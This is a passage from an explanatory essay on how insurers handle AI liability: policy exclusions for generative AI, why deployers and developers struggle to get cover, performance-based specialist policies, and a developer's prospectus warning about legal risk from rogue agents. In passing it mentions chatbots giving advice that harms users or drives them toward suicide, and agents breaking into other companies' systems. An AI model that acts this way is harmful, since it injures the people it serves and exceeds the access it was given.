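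Another form excludes only personal and advertising injury. A business with that form would not be covered if its chatbot defamed someone, but could still be covered if the chatbot's advice caused a stroke. Insurers do separate failures to that extent, but they sort them by the kind of damage, as European legislators do.

By August 2026, insurers had 2,369 recorded generative AI exclusions in force, and no state-approved product replaced the missing cover (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). Other policies don't mention AI, which a think-tank has warned could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad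 AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

These exclusions mostly affect deployers. If the tea shop whose chatbot advised Daniel had such an exclusion in its policy, his sister might win her case against the shop and collect very little. She would then have more reason to pursue the developer, as Vitek's patients pursued DuPont. Developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. One of its sources said the true figure was much lower, and all agreed that the cover was far too small for the claims the company might face.

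There is no public evidence that insurers charge different premiums for different failure types. Existing specialist policies tend to cover what an insurer can measure. One, designed by the start-up Armilla and sold at Lloyd's of London since 2025, pays when a model performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. An insurer can count a support chatbot's errors before and after an update. It has much less evidence for estimating the chance that months of conversation will make someone suicidal, or that agents will break into another company's systems. Premiums would therefore encourage developers to reduce errors first, even if other failures did more harm.

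Contracts may not protect developers from liability for what their agents do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The company adds that its contractual limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate", as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports. It also says the law has not settled whether an agent's actions are a product or a service, or when they bind the customer who deployed it. An insurer would need both answers before it could price the risk. Until courts or legislators provide them, a developer can limit its exposure mainly by making its agents safer or giving them less to do.
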